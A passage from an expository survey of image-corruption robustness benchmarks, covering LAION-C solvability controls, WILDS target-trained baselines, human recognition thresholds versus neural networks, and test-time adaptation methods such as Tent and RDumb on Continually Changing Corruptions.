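Even at full strength, Vertical Lines, Glitched and Luminance Checkerboard are clearly solvable, and Geometric Shapes is largely solvable. By Fano's inequality, 90.0% accuracy on Vertical Lines requires at least 3.1 of the 4 bits needed to identify one of 16 equally common classes.

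Fine-tuned accuracy on Stickers fell steeply across the levels covered by the average: 98.8% at level 1, 96.5% at level 2, 63.7% at level 3, 31.8% at level 4 and 14.3% at level 5. If the whole test set was used, each figure is based on 4,368 pictures, so 14.3% is too far above the chance level of 6.25% to be sampling error. But it guarantees only about 0.06 bits of label information. Even if the whole discrepancy in the Stickers average came from level 5, accuracy there would be at most about 46%.

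Mosaic is in between. If the tile size is in pixels, a 224×224 picture at level 5 has 64 tiles. Each tile's replacement depends only on its average colour, so by the data processing inequality the mosaic contains no more information about the label than an 8×8 thumbnail. The fine-tuned model still identified nearly half the pictures correctly.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Stickers and Mosaic may be too difficult at the highest levels, and that more careful fine-tuning might improve the results. If 336,000 pictures were spread evenly over 30 combinations of distortion and level, each combination would get only about 11,200. A stronger test would be to train on level 5 of Stickers alone, with several network designs and increasing amounts of data. If accuracy kept rising with more data, the 14.3% would not be the limit. If it levelled off for every design, lost information would become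 a more likely explanation, though not a proven one.

### An upper bound that is really a lower bound

Li and colleagues call the fine-tuned accuracy an "upper bound" that no normal model can be expected to reach. This is reasonable for a model that has never seen the distortions, since the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of labelled examples of them. For the task itself, however, the fine-tuned accuracy is a lower bound, because the best possible accuracy must be at least as high.

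The expectation also fails in one case. A smaller Vision Transformer, pre-trained by OpenAI and never fine-tuned on LAION-C, averaged 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, compared with 97.8% for the fine-tuned ViT-Huge. The difference is small, but it shows that even a model without this fine-tuning can exceed the control score.

On Vertical Lines, the best model in the published results that was not trained on the distortion averaged 58.2%, more than 35 points below the fine-tuned model. A model can gain those points with labelled examples of the distortion, but the experiment doesn't show whether a method could gain them without such examples. On Geometric Shapes, the best model not trained on the distortion averaged 81.0%, within 9 points of the fine-tuned score, so most of that accuracy is attainable without such training.

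That model may have been partly prepared for the task. It belongs to the EVA family, whose pre-training involves predicting the hidden parts of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with occlusion, even though the model never saw these particular shapes.

### People and unprepared models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, collecting 11,400 answers. Each person looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The practice rounds used different distortions so that nobody could adapt to the test distortions beforehand. Participants earned a cash bonus for high accuracy. The table compares their average accuracy over the five levels with that of the best unprepared model in the published results.

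| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Best unprepared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

People and models performed similarly on the first three distortions, though people outperformed every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. Models did much better than people on the last three distortions.

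Each person apparently saw two distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so only about six people saw any one distortion. One person's score on 300 pictures has a sampling error of about 3 points, and choosing the best of six scores favours whoever was lucky. The small differences on Vertical Lines and Glitched are therefore inconclusive, but those on the last three distortions are much too large to be chance.

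The best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept text and images, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the test pictures.

Model accuracy also varied more on LAION-C than on older benchmarks. For nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, another web collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% on other common benchmarks. The evaluation covered all levels, so some of that spread may come from differences between levels rather than between models.

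The ranking changed too. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks was 0.66. If there were no ties, about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks.

### Cues that people would not use

Li and colleagues concede that the fine-tuned model probably uses features that people would not, including "spurious" ones. They estimate that the strongest Stickers level hides 91.6% of the object and the strongest Geometric Shapes level 93.2%. A model may then recognise a boat from a strip of water at the edge of the picture.

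People and models also tend to fail on different pictures. To measure this, Li and colleagues used error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is 0.3. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, which suggests that people and models rely on partly different information. These comparisons involved unprepared models, so they are only indirect evidence about the fine-tuned one.

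Solvability depends on every cue that predicts the label, so a background cue such as a strip of water counts. The control is valid if the benchmark is meant to measure classification accuracy on pictures of this kind. If the benchmark is meant to measure object recognition, a high control score may be misleading, because the object could be completely hidden. A designer could train a second control on pictures with the object removed. Any accuracy above chance would then come from the background, or from the shape of the gap if the removal left one.

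### Telling a harder test set from a real shift

Training on the target distribution can also show whether a naturally occurring test set is harder than the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real shifts, includes a task of finding wheat heads in pictures of fields, with training pictures from Europe and test pictures from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the task is harder there even for a model trained on pictures of those fields.

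Let A(S→T) be the score of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. The usual measure of a drop is A(S→S) − A(S→T), which is the sum of two parts:

- A(S→S) − A(T→T), the difference in difficulty between source and target
- A(T→T) − A(S→T), the cost of training on the source instead of the target

*WILDS* reports all three scores for a genetics dataset that it examined but left out of the benchmark. The task is to predict where a protein called MAX binds to DNA in liver cells, after training on other types of cell. Performance is measured by average precision, which is higher when the model ranks true binding sites above other sites. The model scored 68.3 on the cell types it was trained on and 45.0 on liver cells, while a model trained on liver cells scored 57.6 on liver cells. Harder data therefore accounts for 10.7 points of the 23.3-point drop, and the shift accounts for the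 other 12.6. This split is approximate because the liver model had data from only one cell type. A better liver model would increase the share due to the shift.

None of the ten official datasets uses a model trained only on the target, because a fair comparison would need about as many labelled target examples as source examples. For four of them, *WILDS* uses a mixture of source and target data instead. On the same target test sets, this raised the score:

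- from 29.9% to 39.8% for identifying genetic treatments from pictures of cells
- from 49.6% to 63.3% for wheat detection
- from 32.3% to 48.6% for satellite images, in the worst-performing region
- from 0.45 to 0.60 for predicting wealth from satellite images, measured by correlation

Both models in each pair are tested on the same data, so harder test data can't explain the gap between them. Yao and colleagues used the same design when they trained on all years of Wild-Time. The mixed model may understate the achievable performance because it also has to fit the source data.

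Designers of corruption benchmarks can distort as many labelled training images as they like, so they can train a separate model for each corruption and level, using only images distorted in that way.

Training on the target does not always help. *WILDS* also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The threshold was set so that the model flagged 60% of all the people who had weapons. Precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon, was 0.135 for Black pedestrians and 0.362 for white pedestrians when the model was trained on all groups. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave a precision of 0.131 for that group, so the disparity didn't come from a lack of training data about them.

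*WILDS* concludes that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped under this policy were also five times less likely than white people to have a weapon, which by itself lowers precision. But the model was a logistic regression, a simple linear method, and used mainly 29 features from a police form. Its failure to improve doesn't rule out a better model, and *WILDS* suggests that more features might be needed.

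## Where human observers stop recognising corrupted images

Human observers are another way to check whether a corrupted task is solvable, and they need no training on the corruption first. If they can name the objects in corrupted images, the images still contain enough information to solve the task, and the original labels still apply. The corruption strength at which people stop recognising objects depends partly on the experiment's design.

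### How researchers measure recognition

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) used a typical design. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, a picture appears for 200, and a noise pattern called a mask replaces it for another 200. The observer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as knife, bear or truck, and must guess if unsure. A missing answer counts as an error.

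The short display and the mask limit feedback from later to earlier stages of visual processing in the brain. The networks in the comparison had no such feedback. Nobody saw the same picture twice, because remembering a clear version would make a corrupted one easier to recognise.

Plotting accuracy against corruption strength usually gives an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near its maximum under weak corruption, drops steeply over a middle range and levels off at chance. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual formula:

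accuracy at signal strength x = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x).

F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the signal gets stronger. The guess rate γ is the chance level, 1/16 in the design above. The lapse rate λ covers errors unrelated to the picture, such as clicking on the wrong icon.

A threshold is the corruption strength at which accuracy crosses a chosen value, often 50%. Geirhos and colleagues estimated it by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measurements. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, instead fitted a smooth curve for each of 20 observers. They blended each picture with noise and expressed the threshold as the picture's share of the mixture. On average, observers reached 50% accuracy at a share of 0.255 when every pixel had independent noise, and at 0.315 when the noise had large-scale structure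 like that of natural images.

People still recognise many objects beyond the 50% threshold, because 50% is far above chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analysed human answers for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four participants per combination. Accuracy was significantly above chance in 54 of them. The 11 exceptions included 1% contrast, the strongest uniform noise and the strongest blur. In one of the 11, guessing would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time, so a larger experiment might have found some recognition there.

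### Viewing time, choices and practice

Longer viewing makes little difference for clear pictures. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that people who saw an object for 100 milliseconds were about 92% as accurate as those who saw it for 2 seconds, in a task where random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

For barely recognisable pictures, the difference can be large. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, tested 332 people on small greyscale crops of ten objects. Each crop was minimal, meaning that cutting or shrinking it slightly more would make it unrecognisable. Recognition depended heavily on viewing time:

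| Viewing time | Minimal crops recognised |
|---|---|
| 200 ms, then a mask | 18% |
| 500 ms, then a mask | 45% |
| 1,000 ms, then a mask | 50% |
| 2,000 ms, then a mask | 60% |
| Unlimited | 69% |

With slightly larger crops, recognition rose from 34% at 200 milliseconds to 93% with unlimited time. *SATBench* (2022) found that people also trade accuracy for speed on noisy and blurred pictures, so a picture that they fail to recognise in 200 milliseconds may be recognisable with more time. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures a picture's difficulty by the minimum viewing time people need to recognise it.

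The number of choices changes the score even when the pictures stay the same. An observer who recognises 40% of the pictures and guesses on the rest scores about 44% with 16 choices and 70% with two. With two choices, guessing alone gives 50%, so the threshold has to be higher, for example 75%. The similarity of the choices matters too, because telling two breeds of dog apart takes finer detail than telling a dog from a truck.

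Practice can lower a person's threshold. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) had 20 people identify 800 noisy pictures over four sessions of about an hour each. Afterwards, they could recognise new pictures in stronger noise. In a second experiment, one group practised on eight kinds of animal and another on eight kinds of object, such as teapots and jeeps. Each group improved only on the categories it had practised, so the participants had learned how those things look in noise rather than how to ignore noise in general.

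### Contrast, noise and eidolons

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary photographs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Five observers took part in each of the experiments on contrast, noise and a distortion called an eidolon. Eidolons scramble a picture's local structure in a controlled way and are meant to resemble how objects look at the edge of vision.

At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 scored 91–94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, while VGG-16 lost it at about the same rate as people. At 1% contrast, people, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were at chance, but VGG-16 scored 17.5%.

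People and the networks differed much more clearly under noise. The table gives accuracy without noise and with uniform noise of width 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the noise width at which each reached the same accuracy, to within 5 percentage points.

| Observer | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Width for about 46% accuracy | Width for about 17% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
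| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on clean pictures, yet people tolerated more than three times as much noise. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures, while people spread their guesses over the categories.

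People and networks recognised weakly distorted eidolons with similarly high accuracy, and both fell to chance under the strongest distortion. Between these extremes, people were more accurate, averaging 75.3% at one intermediate setting compared with 38.3% for the networks. Few people have seen an eidolon, so Geirhos and colleagues argue that earlier exposure to the distortion cannot explain the human advantage.

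These network scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from three networks designed between 2012 and 2015 and not trained on the distortions. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown in their 2018 experiments that networks trained on a distortion could outperform people on it.

### Noise and blur on ten breeds of dog

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested whether training networks on noisy or blurred images would close the gap between their accuracy and that of humans. They used ten dog breeds from ImageNet, such as dalmatians and golden retrievers, and applied five levels of each distortion. The standard deviation ranged from 2 to 10 for Gaussian blur and from 40 to 200 for Gaussian noise. They extended the noise range after preliminary tests showed that people were still highly accurate at 100.

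Fifteen people took part online, and the researchers excluded one who scored 8% on clean pictures. Participants had no time limit and could look at labelled examples of each breed while deciding. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was 92.9%.

The experiment began with the strongest distortion of each picture so that participants could not rely on their memory of clearer versions. They saw a weaker version later only if their answer was wrong; otherwise, the researchers counted all weaker versions as correct without showing them. Someone who guessed independently at all five levels would therefore have a 41% chance of being right at least once and getting credit at the weakest level. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that gives the same answer at every level has only a 10% chance of getting that credit by luck.

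Dodge and Karam fine-tuned VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception on noisy or blurred images. This made the networks more accurate, but people still did far better. Blur reduced human accuracy faster than noise did, while noise was the greater problem for the networks. A difficulty ranking based on one network may therefore not hold for people.

The fine-tuning used only 250 photographs, 25 of each breed, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of what networks can learn. Jang and colleagues later trained VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, on noisy pictures from their 16 categories. Its noise threshold was better than that of all 20 human observers, for both types of noise. After training, the network also performed better with independent pixel noise than with noise that had large-scale structure, as people do, whereas before training it had shown the opposite pattern.

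### Testing the whole range of visual change

These experiments and ImageNet-C use a few fixed settings for each corruption, but the same setting can affect two pictures very differently. For example, brightening may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but hide the object in a pale one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures corruption by its visible effect on each picture.

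They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality. From statistical models of photographs and human vision, it estimates how much information a person could extract from the corrupted picture, as a share of what the original offers. Visual change is then

v = max(0, 1 − VIF).

The image degradation score is 0 for an unchanged or improved picture and 1 when all visual information is gone. In one example, a trace of frost scored 0.005, and two heavier layers scored 0.71 and 0.96.

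The test has three steps:

1. Draw a random picture and a random corruption setting, apply the corruption and calculate v. Shen and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures for each corruption in this way.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 bins and calculate accuracy in each.
3. Fit a smooth curve that never rises as v increases. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over the whole range.

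The score is an area, so a bin's weight does not depend on how many images it contains. ImageNet-C averages over all its images, so its score depends on how they are distributed along the scale.

The human curves come from 7,718 people on a crowdsourcing site, who classified pictures with 14 types of corruption. As in the laboratory, they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals, about 16 per person, so the curves describe average people with little practice.

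Shen and colleagues compare a model with people using two numbers. Let h(v) be human accuracy at visual change v, m(v) the model's accuracy, and A_h and A_m the areas under the two curves. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

HMRI = 1 − (1/A_h) · ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv,

MRSI = (1/A_m) · ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. HMRI is 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people everywhere. MRSI is above 0 if the model beats people anywhere. Suppose the human area is 0.80, and the model loses 0.20 to people under weak corruption but gains 0.02 under strong corruption. HMRI is then 0.75. The model's area is 0.62, so MRSI is about 0.03. Keeping the two numbers separate prevents a lead in one range from hiding a shortfall in another.

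### What fixed severities had missed

Shen and colleagues counted how many of the bins contained at least 20 pictures:

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
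| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

Almost all of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise pictures have a visual change above 0.5, and its defocus blur pictures lie between 0.2 and 0.8. These limited ranges affect comparisons between models. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better over the full range. The ranking of two variants of another network, SIN, reversed. The new test also has gaps for shot and impulse noise, where random settings rarely produce small visual changes, so that part of the curve depends on interpolation from the accuracy on clean pictures.

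None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range, and the largest gaps were for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people only when visual change exceeded about 0.85. Under uniform noise, the larger of two related vision transformers was closer to human accuracy up to a visual change of 0.8, but its accuracy then fell rapidly. The smaller one stayed more accurate beyond that point, so it had the higher MRSI and the lower HMRI.

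Part of the gap came from training. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures covering the wider range. Its HMRI rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost.

The same method can measure consistency, meaning whether an observer gives a picture the same label before and after corruption. Every network scored higher than people under very weak Gaussian noise. But no participant saw both versions of a picture, so disagreements between people probably lowered the human score.

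Human accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable across four types of noise, and also across five types of blur. Researchers could therefore reuse human results within each group instead of running new experiments. The networks' accuracy varied more between types, and under strong corruption it was higher with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

Under noise, human accuracy began to fall quickly only at a visual change of about 0.8. People can evidently still recognise the object when a picture has lost most of its visual information, as estimated by VIF. The visual change scale is useful for spreading test pictures evenly, but it does not measure how much information about the label remains. It also applies only to changes in pixel values, not to geometric changes such as rotation.

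### What human success and failure prove

Human accuracy on corrupted pictures, like a trained network's accuracy, is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. People scored 75.3% on eidolons, so this task was largely solvable, even though the networks of the time did badly. The score also supports the labels, because people who saw only the distorted pictures mostly chose the clean pictures' categories.

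Human success at recognising corrupted images doesn't show that a network could learn the shift from clean ImageNet. People have spent years looking at moving objects in rain, fog and poor light, and a network with only ImageNet's photographs has much less to learn from.

Human failure is weaker evidence, because people use only part of the information in a picture. When researchers know exactly how the pictures were made, they can measure how much people miss. *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) compared human performance on computer drawings with that of an ideal observer, the best possible classifier for those drawings. The drawings showed a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each from eight viewpoints.

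Efficiency can be measured as the noise variance a person tolerates divided by the variance the ideal observer tolerates at the same accuracy. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) cites efficiencies of 3% to 6% from the 1995 experiment. At 5%, the ideal observer tolerates 20 times as much variance as a person, or about 4.5 times the standard deviation. People therefore fail across a wide range of noise levels at which the task is still solvable. In *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) tested whether poor use of fine detail was the cause. They rejected that explanation because removing the detail did not improve efficiency.

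Kumbhar and colleagues found an even larger difference on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, where one person had an efficiency of about 0.6% relative to a network trained with noise. This figure is a rough estimate because the person had to answer within a second and the researchers matched human time to network computation by eye.

VGG-16, an ordinary network without special training, scored 17.5% at 1% contrast, nearly three times chance. This is a simpler counterexample to Xu and colleagues' claim that images lack enough information for recognition in the conditions where people score at chance, which include 1% contrast. The information was there, but the differences in brightness were too faint for people to use. More recently, Li and colleagues found that the best models match or outperform the best human observers on several LAION-C distortions.

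Practice accounts for some of the networks' advantage over people. In Jang and Tong's first experiment, six networks trained on 800 noisy pictures had better thresholds than people who had not practised. Once people had practised on the same pictures, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only six networks and 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

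### When human recognition is the right limit

The case for limiting corruption to what people can recognise depends on what the label means. If the task is to decide whether drivers can read a road sign, the correct answer changes from "legible" to "illegible" once fog prevents them from reading it, even if a model can still decipher it. If the task is to identify the sign, fog does not change the correct answer, and a model may still recognise the sign when people no longer can.

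ImageNet has elements of both, because its labels refer to real objects but people assigned them by looking at photographs. Geirhos and colleagues call human labellers "the ultimate guardians of what counts as right or wrong". Those labellers judged the clean photograph, and the corrupted copy keeps its label.

A human limit also makes sense when the purpose is to compare how people and machines see. Xu and colleagues study whether models make the same mistakes as people, and they exclude conditions in which people score at chance, because human errors there are close to random and agreement with them means little. In the remaining conditions, convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like under severe distortion.

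A machine that takes over a human task, such as spotting pedestrians, should recognise at least what a person would, but there is no reason to stop testing it where people begin to fail. If a person has to check each answer, however, images that nobody can recognise are a problem because the checker cannot tell whether the machine was right.

The purpose also determines which human score to use. A 200-millisecond display with a mask is suitable for comparing people with networks without feedback. To find out whether a task is solvable, researchers should give people practice and unlimited time, because the relevant score is the highest accuracy anyone can reach.

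## What adapting models gain as corruption grows stronger

Test-time adaptation gives a network only the corrupted test images, without labels, as they arrive. That is much less help than a network gets from retraining on labelled corrupted images, which the rules of most benchmarks forbid, or than human observers get from years of experience with rain, fog and poor light. High accuracy after adaptation shows that the task is solvable and that a method can learn the shift from clean training data and unlabelled images.

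### Updating the normalisation statistics

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each filter, such a layer converts the filter's output z to

γ · (z − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's output, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An ordinary network keeps using the μ and σ from its clean training data.

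Suppose a filter's output z has a mean μ of 2 and a standard deviation σ of 1 on clean photographs, and fog changes these to 5 and 0.5. If the model still normalizes with the clean statistics, (z − μ)/σ averages 3 on foggy photographs instead of 0, so later layers receive values far outside their usual range. The first step of adaptation is to recompute μ and σ from the current batch of test images, which returns the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 without labels or training.

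This repair is exact if the corruption only shifts and rescales the filter's output. It cannot restore differences between pictures that the corruption has erased. The batch also needs a typical mix of classes, because if it contained only frogs, the layer would subtract part of the signal that identifies them as frogs. Schneider and colleagues used this repair alone in their ImageNet-C experiments.

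### Lowering the entropy of the predictions

*Tent* (2020) adds a second step, which lowers the entropy of the network's class probabilities. For example, entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.72 bits when a prediction of 70% wolf and 30% dog becomes 80% wolf and 20% dog. For each batch, Tent calculates how small changes to γ and β would affect the average entropy, then adjusts them slightly to lower it. These adjustments normally carry over to the next batch, while all other weights stay fixed.

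The method relies on networks usually being more accurate when they are confident. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives a related motivation, that many shifts mainly lower a network's confidence without changing its predicted class. Sharpening an already correct prediction does not itself improve accuracy, but all images share the same γ and β, so an update that suits the clearer images can also change the predictions for unclear ones.

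The network's starting accuracy matters because entropy does not depend on whether an answer is right. Suppose 100 corrupted pictures of frogs have similar features, and the network labels 60 of them "frog" and 40 "bird". Similar pictures receive similar updates, so lowering the entropy tends to pull the whole group towards the majority answer, and accuracy rises from 60% towards 100%. If the network starts by labelling 40 of them "frog" and 60 "bird", the same procedure tends to pull accuracy towards zero.

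With 1,000 classes, a network can gain from adapting even when its initial accuracy is far below 50%, because the correct label only has to be the most common answer within its group. At chance accuracy, the most common answer is unrelated to the correct one, so the network trains on its own errors.

### Individual mistakes matter less than the features

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much Tent depends on correct first guesses. They adapted a network to ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 3 and measured its accuracy on separate images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points. When they removed the 45% of images that the network had initially classified correctly and adapted it to the rest, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. Even when they removed all images whose true label was among the network's ten most probable answers, accuracy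 rose by 7.9 points.

So Tent can improve a network using only images that the network gets wrong. But the network was still far above chance on this kind of noise, and its features already separated many of the classes. The experiment does not show that Tent would work for a network without such features.

The researchers also tracked the features of a ResNet-50 over 50,000 steps of adaptation on three corruption benchmarks and found two phases. At first, the test images formed tighter clusters that stayed close to the average features of the corresponding clean classes, and accuracy rose. Later, the clusters usually tightened further, but they drifted away from the clean classes, and accuracy fell more the further they drifted (correlation −0.79).

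### How a model collapses

A collapsed model gives nearly every image one of a few labels. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. A shift can push images of several classes into the region the network assigns to one class. Lowering the entropy then pulls this mixed group closer together instead of separating the classes, and each update makes the next one more biased.

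One experiment compared how often a version of ResNet-50 predicted a class before and after entropy minimisation. The network normalises each image separately, so re-estimated batch statistics did not affect the results.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
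| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Tissue images, one new hospital | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue images, another new hospital | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Fog probably makes many photographs look like steaming geysers. At the first hospital, adaptation reduced the bias, so a moderate imbalance does not always lead to collapse.

Their remedy divides each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of images that currently receive the same predicted label. With 1,000 classes, an image labelled "geyser" in the foggy set would start with a weight of about 0.004, compared with 1 for a label that the network predicts for 0.1% of images. This prevented collapse in their experiments. It works best when the classes are about equally common, which can't be determined from the images alone.

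Collapse can occur even when a good solution is available. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with two classes of points in a plane and a classifier with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. The experiment rotated the points slightly, added noise mainly across the direction that separates the classes, and ran Tent for 60,000 steps. Accuracy rose and stayed high when the variance in the main noise direction was 4, but rose and then fell when it was 25. Points far out along the noisy direction allow very confident answers, so entropy kept dropping as the classifier relied increasingly on noise. The classifier had reached high accuracy before it failed, so a lack of information did not cause the failure.

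### Continually Changing Corruptions

Tests of long-term adaptation used to join ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. The corruptions in this stream change abruptly and differ widely in difficulty, and the stream can end before a method collapses. The 2023 paper by Press and colleagues therefore introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which they built as follows:

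1. They apply two corruptions to each image, one after the other. Each has a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 settings for every ordered pair of corruptions.
2. They measure the difficulty of each setting by applying it to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recording the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. For all 210 ordered pairs, this took 463 million corrupted images.
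3. They choose a target accuracy and search for a path from one corruption to the next. Each step either lowers the severity of the first by 0.25 or raises that of the second by 0.25, until the first has gone. The algorithm picks the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target.
4. At each setting along the path they draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, crop and flip them at random, and corrupt them. They then continue to a third corruption and so on, up to 7.5 million images per run.

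The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each difficulty has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three orders of corruptions.

The average accuracy along a path can hide large differences between settings. Every path in CCC-Hard has 41 settings, so it must start with one corruption alone at severity 5 and end with the next alone at severity 5. ResNet-50 averages 18.0% on single corruptions at that severity, so the two ends of the path could contribute about 0.9 percentage points of its 1.5% average on CCC-Hard. Where both corruptions are applied together, its accuracy must often be even closer to chance (0.1%).

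Press and colleagues ran several adaptation methods on these streams in batches of 64 images:

- ETA lowers entropy as Tent does, but skips images with very uncertain predictions and those whose predictions resemble earlier ones.
- EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.
- CoTTA trains the network on the predictions of a teacher network and restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step.
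- RDumb is ETA with a complete reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches.

The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy in percent.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
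| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted model. By this definition, Tent collapsed at all three difficulty levels. On CCC-Easy it started from 34%, hundreds of times chance level, so good initial accuracy does not protect a model indefinitely. ETA had averaged 43.8% on the older 750,000-image stream with no sign of collapse.

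Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly. On corruption types reserved for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with every 1,000 and 46.4% with every 2,000, so the exact interval hardly matters once it is long enough.

On CCC-Hard, RDumb gains 8.1 points. New normalisation statistics alone account for 5.3 of them, and entropy training adds the other 2.8.

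### The same stream with a different network

An unadapted Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 22.0% on CCC-Hard, almost 15 times ResNet-50's 1.5% on the same images. By Fano's inequality, 22% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes requires the images to carry at least 1.4 bits of information about the label, while 1.5% accuracy guarantees only 0.04 bits. A designer who judged the stream by ResNet-50 alone could have concluded that the corruption leaves almost nothing to recognise.

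The easy ends of the paths do not explain the result. The ViT averaged 40.1% on single corruptions at severity 5, so the ends would contribute only about 2 of its 22 points.

Which adaptation method helps also depends on the network. EATA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 1.5% to 8.7% but lowered the ViT's from 22.0% to 8.6%. RDumb raised the ViT's accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%. Replacing ResNet-50 with the ViT improved accuracy far more than adapting ResNet-50 with any method in the 2023 comparison.

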